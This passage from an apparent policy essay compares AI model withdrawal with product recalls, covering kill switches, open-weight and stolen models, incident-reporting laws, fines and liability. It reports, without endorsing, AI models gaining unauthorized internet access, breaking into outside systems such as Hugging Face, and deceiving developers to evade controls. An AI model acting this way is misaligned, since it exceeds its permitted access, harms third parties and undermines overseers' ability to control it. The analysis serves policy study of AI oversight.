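A toy company has to find each family and persuade it to act, but a developer can stop serving a hosted model without asking its users. For a hosted model, *c* is therefore close to one, and the share of harm prevented depends almost entirely on how early someone notices the problem. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, certification stopped being worth its cost once later action prevented more than about 56% of the harm. Withdrawing a hosted model could prevent that much if it happened before about 44% of the harm had occurred, but a recall with a *c* of 22% could not, however early it came.

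OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop its own most capable models. It paused their training and evaluation from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

This is good evidence that stopping is technically possible. It is weaker evidence about a commercial model, because the September pause interrupted OpenAI's research, not a service that hospitals and businesses relied on. The 35 seconds also exclude the time before someone gives the order. If the company takes three days to notice a problem, the halt is about 0.01% of the total delay. Fixing the monitoring gaps that METR found at OpenAI would therefore help more than a faster switch.

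A complete shutdown would sometimes do more harm than the fault. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government start by slowing a system down and shut it down completely only if the incident was serious enough (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Developers could also keep an older version ready for customers who can't do without a model. Toy companies have no equivalent of either option.

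### Open-weight and stolen models

For a model whose weights are public, *c* is close to zero where it matters most. A developer can publish a safer version and ask people to switch, and responsible companies would probably do so. Parents keep recalled products mostly because they haven't heard about the recall or don't think the danger is serious, but a criminal who wants a model for hacking keeps the old version because it is dangerous.

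In the autumn of 2026, attackers used AI models that nobody could recall from the market. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The agency said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold.

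Only some of these attacks support a case for testing open models before release. The Japanese reports don't show how many breaches involved AI, let alone an open model. Resold access is a problem with hosted models, and their developers can close the accounts involved once they find them. The British agency also thought the attacks were faster and cheaper rather than new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. For now, better security would help more than any rule about models, but it would help much less against a model that could design a biological virus.

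An American certificate would not have stopped a foreign developer from publishing its weights abroad. The CPSC can seize a toy at the port, but it can't do that with a downloaded file. A law could instead put duties on the American websites that distribute models and the cloud companies that run them, much as the CPSC treated Amazon as responsible for outside sellers' products. The websites could remove a dangerous model, and the cloud companies could refuse to run it. This would make the model harder to get and more expensive to use at scale, but it wouldn't affect copies on private computers.

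If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the developer can no longer fully recall the model. Shutting down the developer's own service would leave the stolen copy running and take the model away from people using it to defend against that copy. The ability to withdraw a model therefore depends partly on protecting its weights from theft.

### Incident reports and fines for developers

State laws give developers deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but the maximum fines are tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). The last column shows how long OpenAI would take to bring in revenue equal to the maximum fine.

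| Law | Deadline for reporting | Maximum fine | OpenAI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 11 to 32 minutes |
| European Union, AI Act | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days |

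A company that expected to lose one large customer by reporting an incident could easily save money by staying silent, although a single incident could involve several violations and bad publicity might cost more than the fine. The European maximum fine is large enough that staying silent could cost more than reporting, but the Commission has had the power to impose it for only a few months.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. A toy company must report a defect that *could* cause a serious injury, while California's law mostly requires a report only after harm has occurred. It covers loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, which must be reported even if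 no harm results. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed this summer injured nobody, and the company found no attempt at concealment, so California probably could not have fined it for failing to report them. A better rule would cover near misses, such as any unauthorized entry by a model into an outside system.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, also argues that the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The public will receive much less. From 2027 the state's emergency office will publish yearly summaries with the companies' names removed, so a hospital choosing between two models won't learn which one had the incidents. Section 6(b) causes the same problem for parents. Secrecy may encourage companies to report more freely, and some details would help attackers, but the state could publish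 the developer's name after a fixed delay, once the weakness had been repaired.

### The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act

The draft SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers unintended actions against third parties, so it fits the Hugging Face hack well. OpenAI did not intend its models to break in, and Hugging Face was an outsider. Under this rule, Hugging Face might not have to show which precaution OpenAI had neglected. A developer could have to pay in proportion to the damage. For any accident the developer could afford to pay for, that would be a much stronger deterrent than a $1 million fine.

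The rule fits deliberate misuse poorly. If a criminal tells an open model to attack a hospital and it does, the developer could argue that nothing unintended happened, because the criminal intended the attack. Congress would need to specify whose intention counts. A patient who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law, because the patient is a user rather than a third party.

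Victims would also need evidence that a particular model caused the damage. A developer that hosts its model has logs of what the model did, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve forensic records after an incident. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what other people's copies do, and a victim might never learn which model an attacker used. The liability rule would therefore be weakest for open-weight models, which also cannot be recalled.
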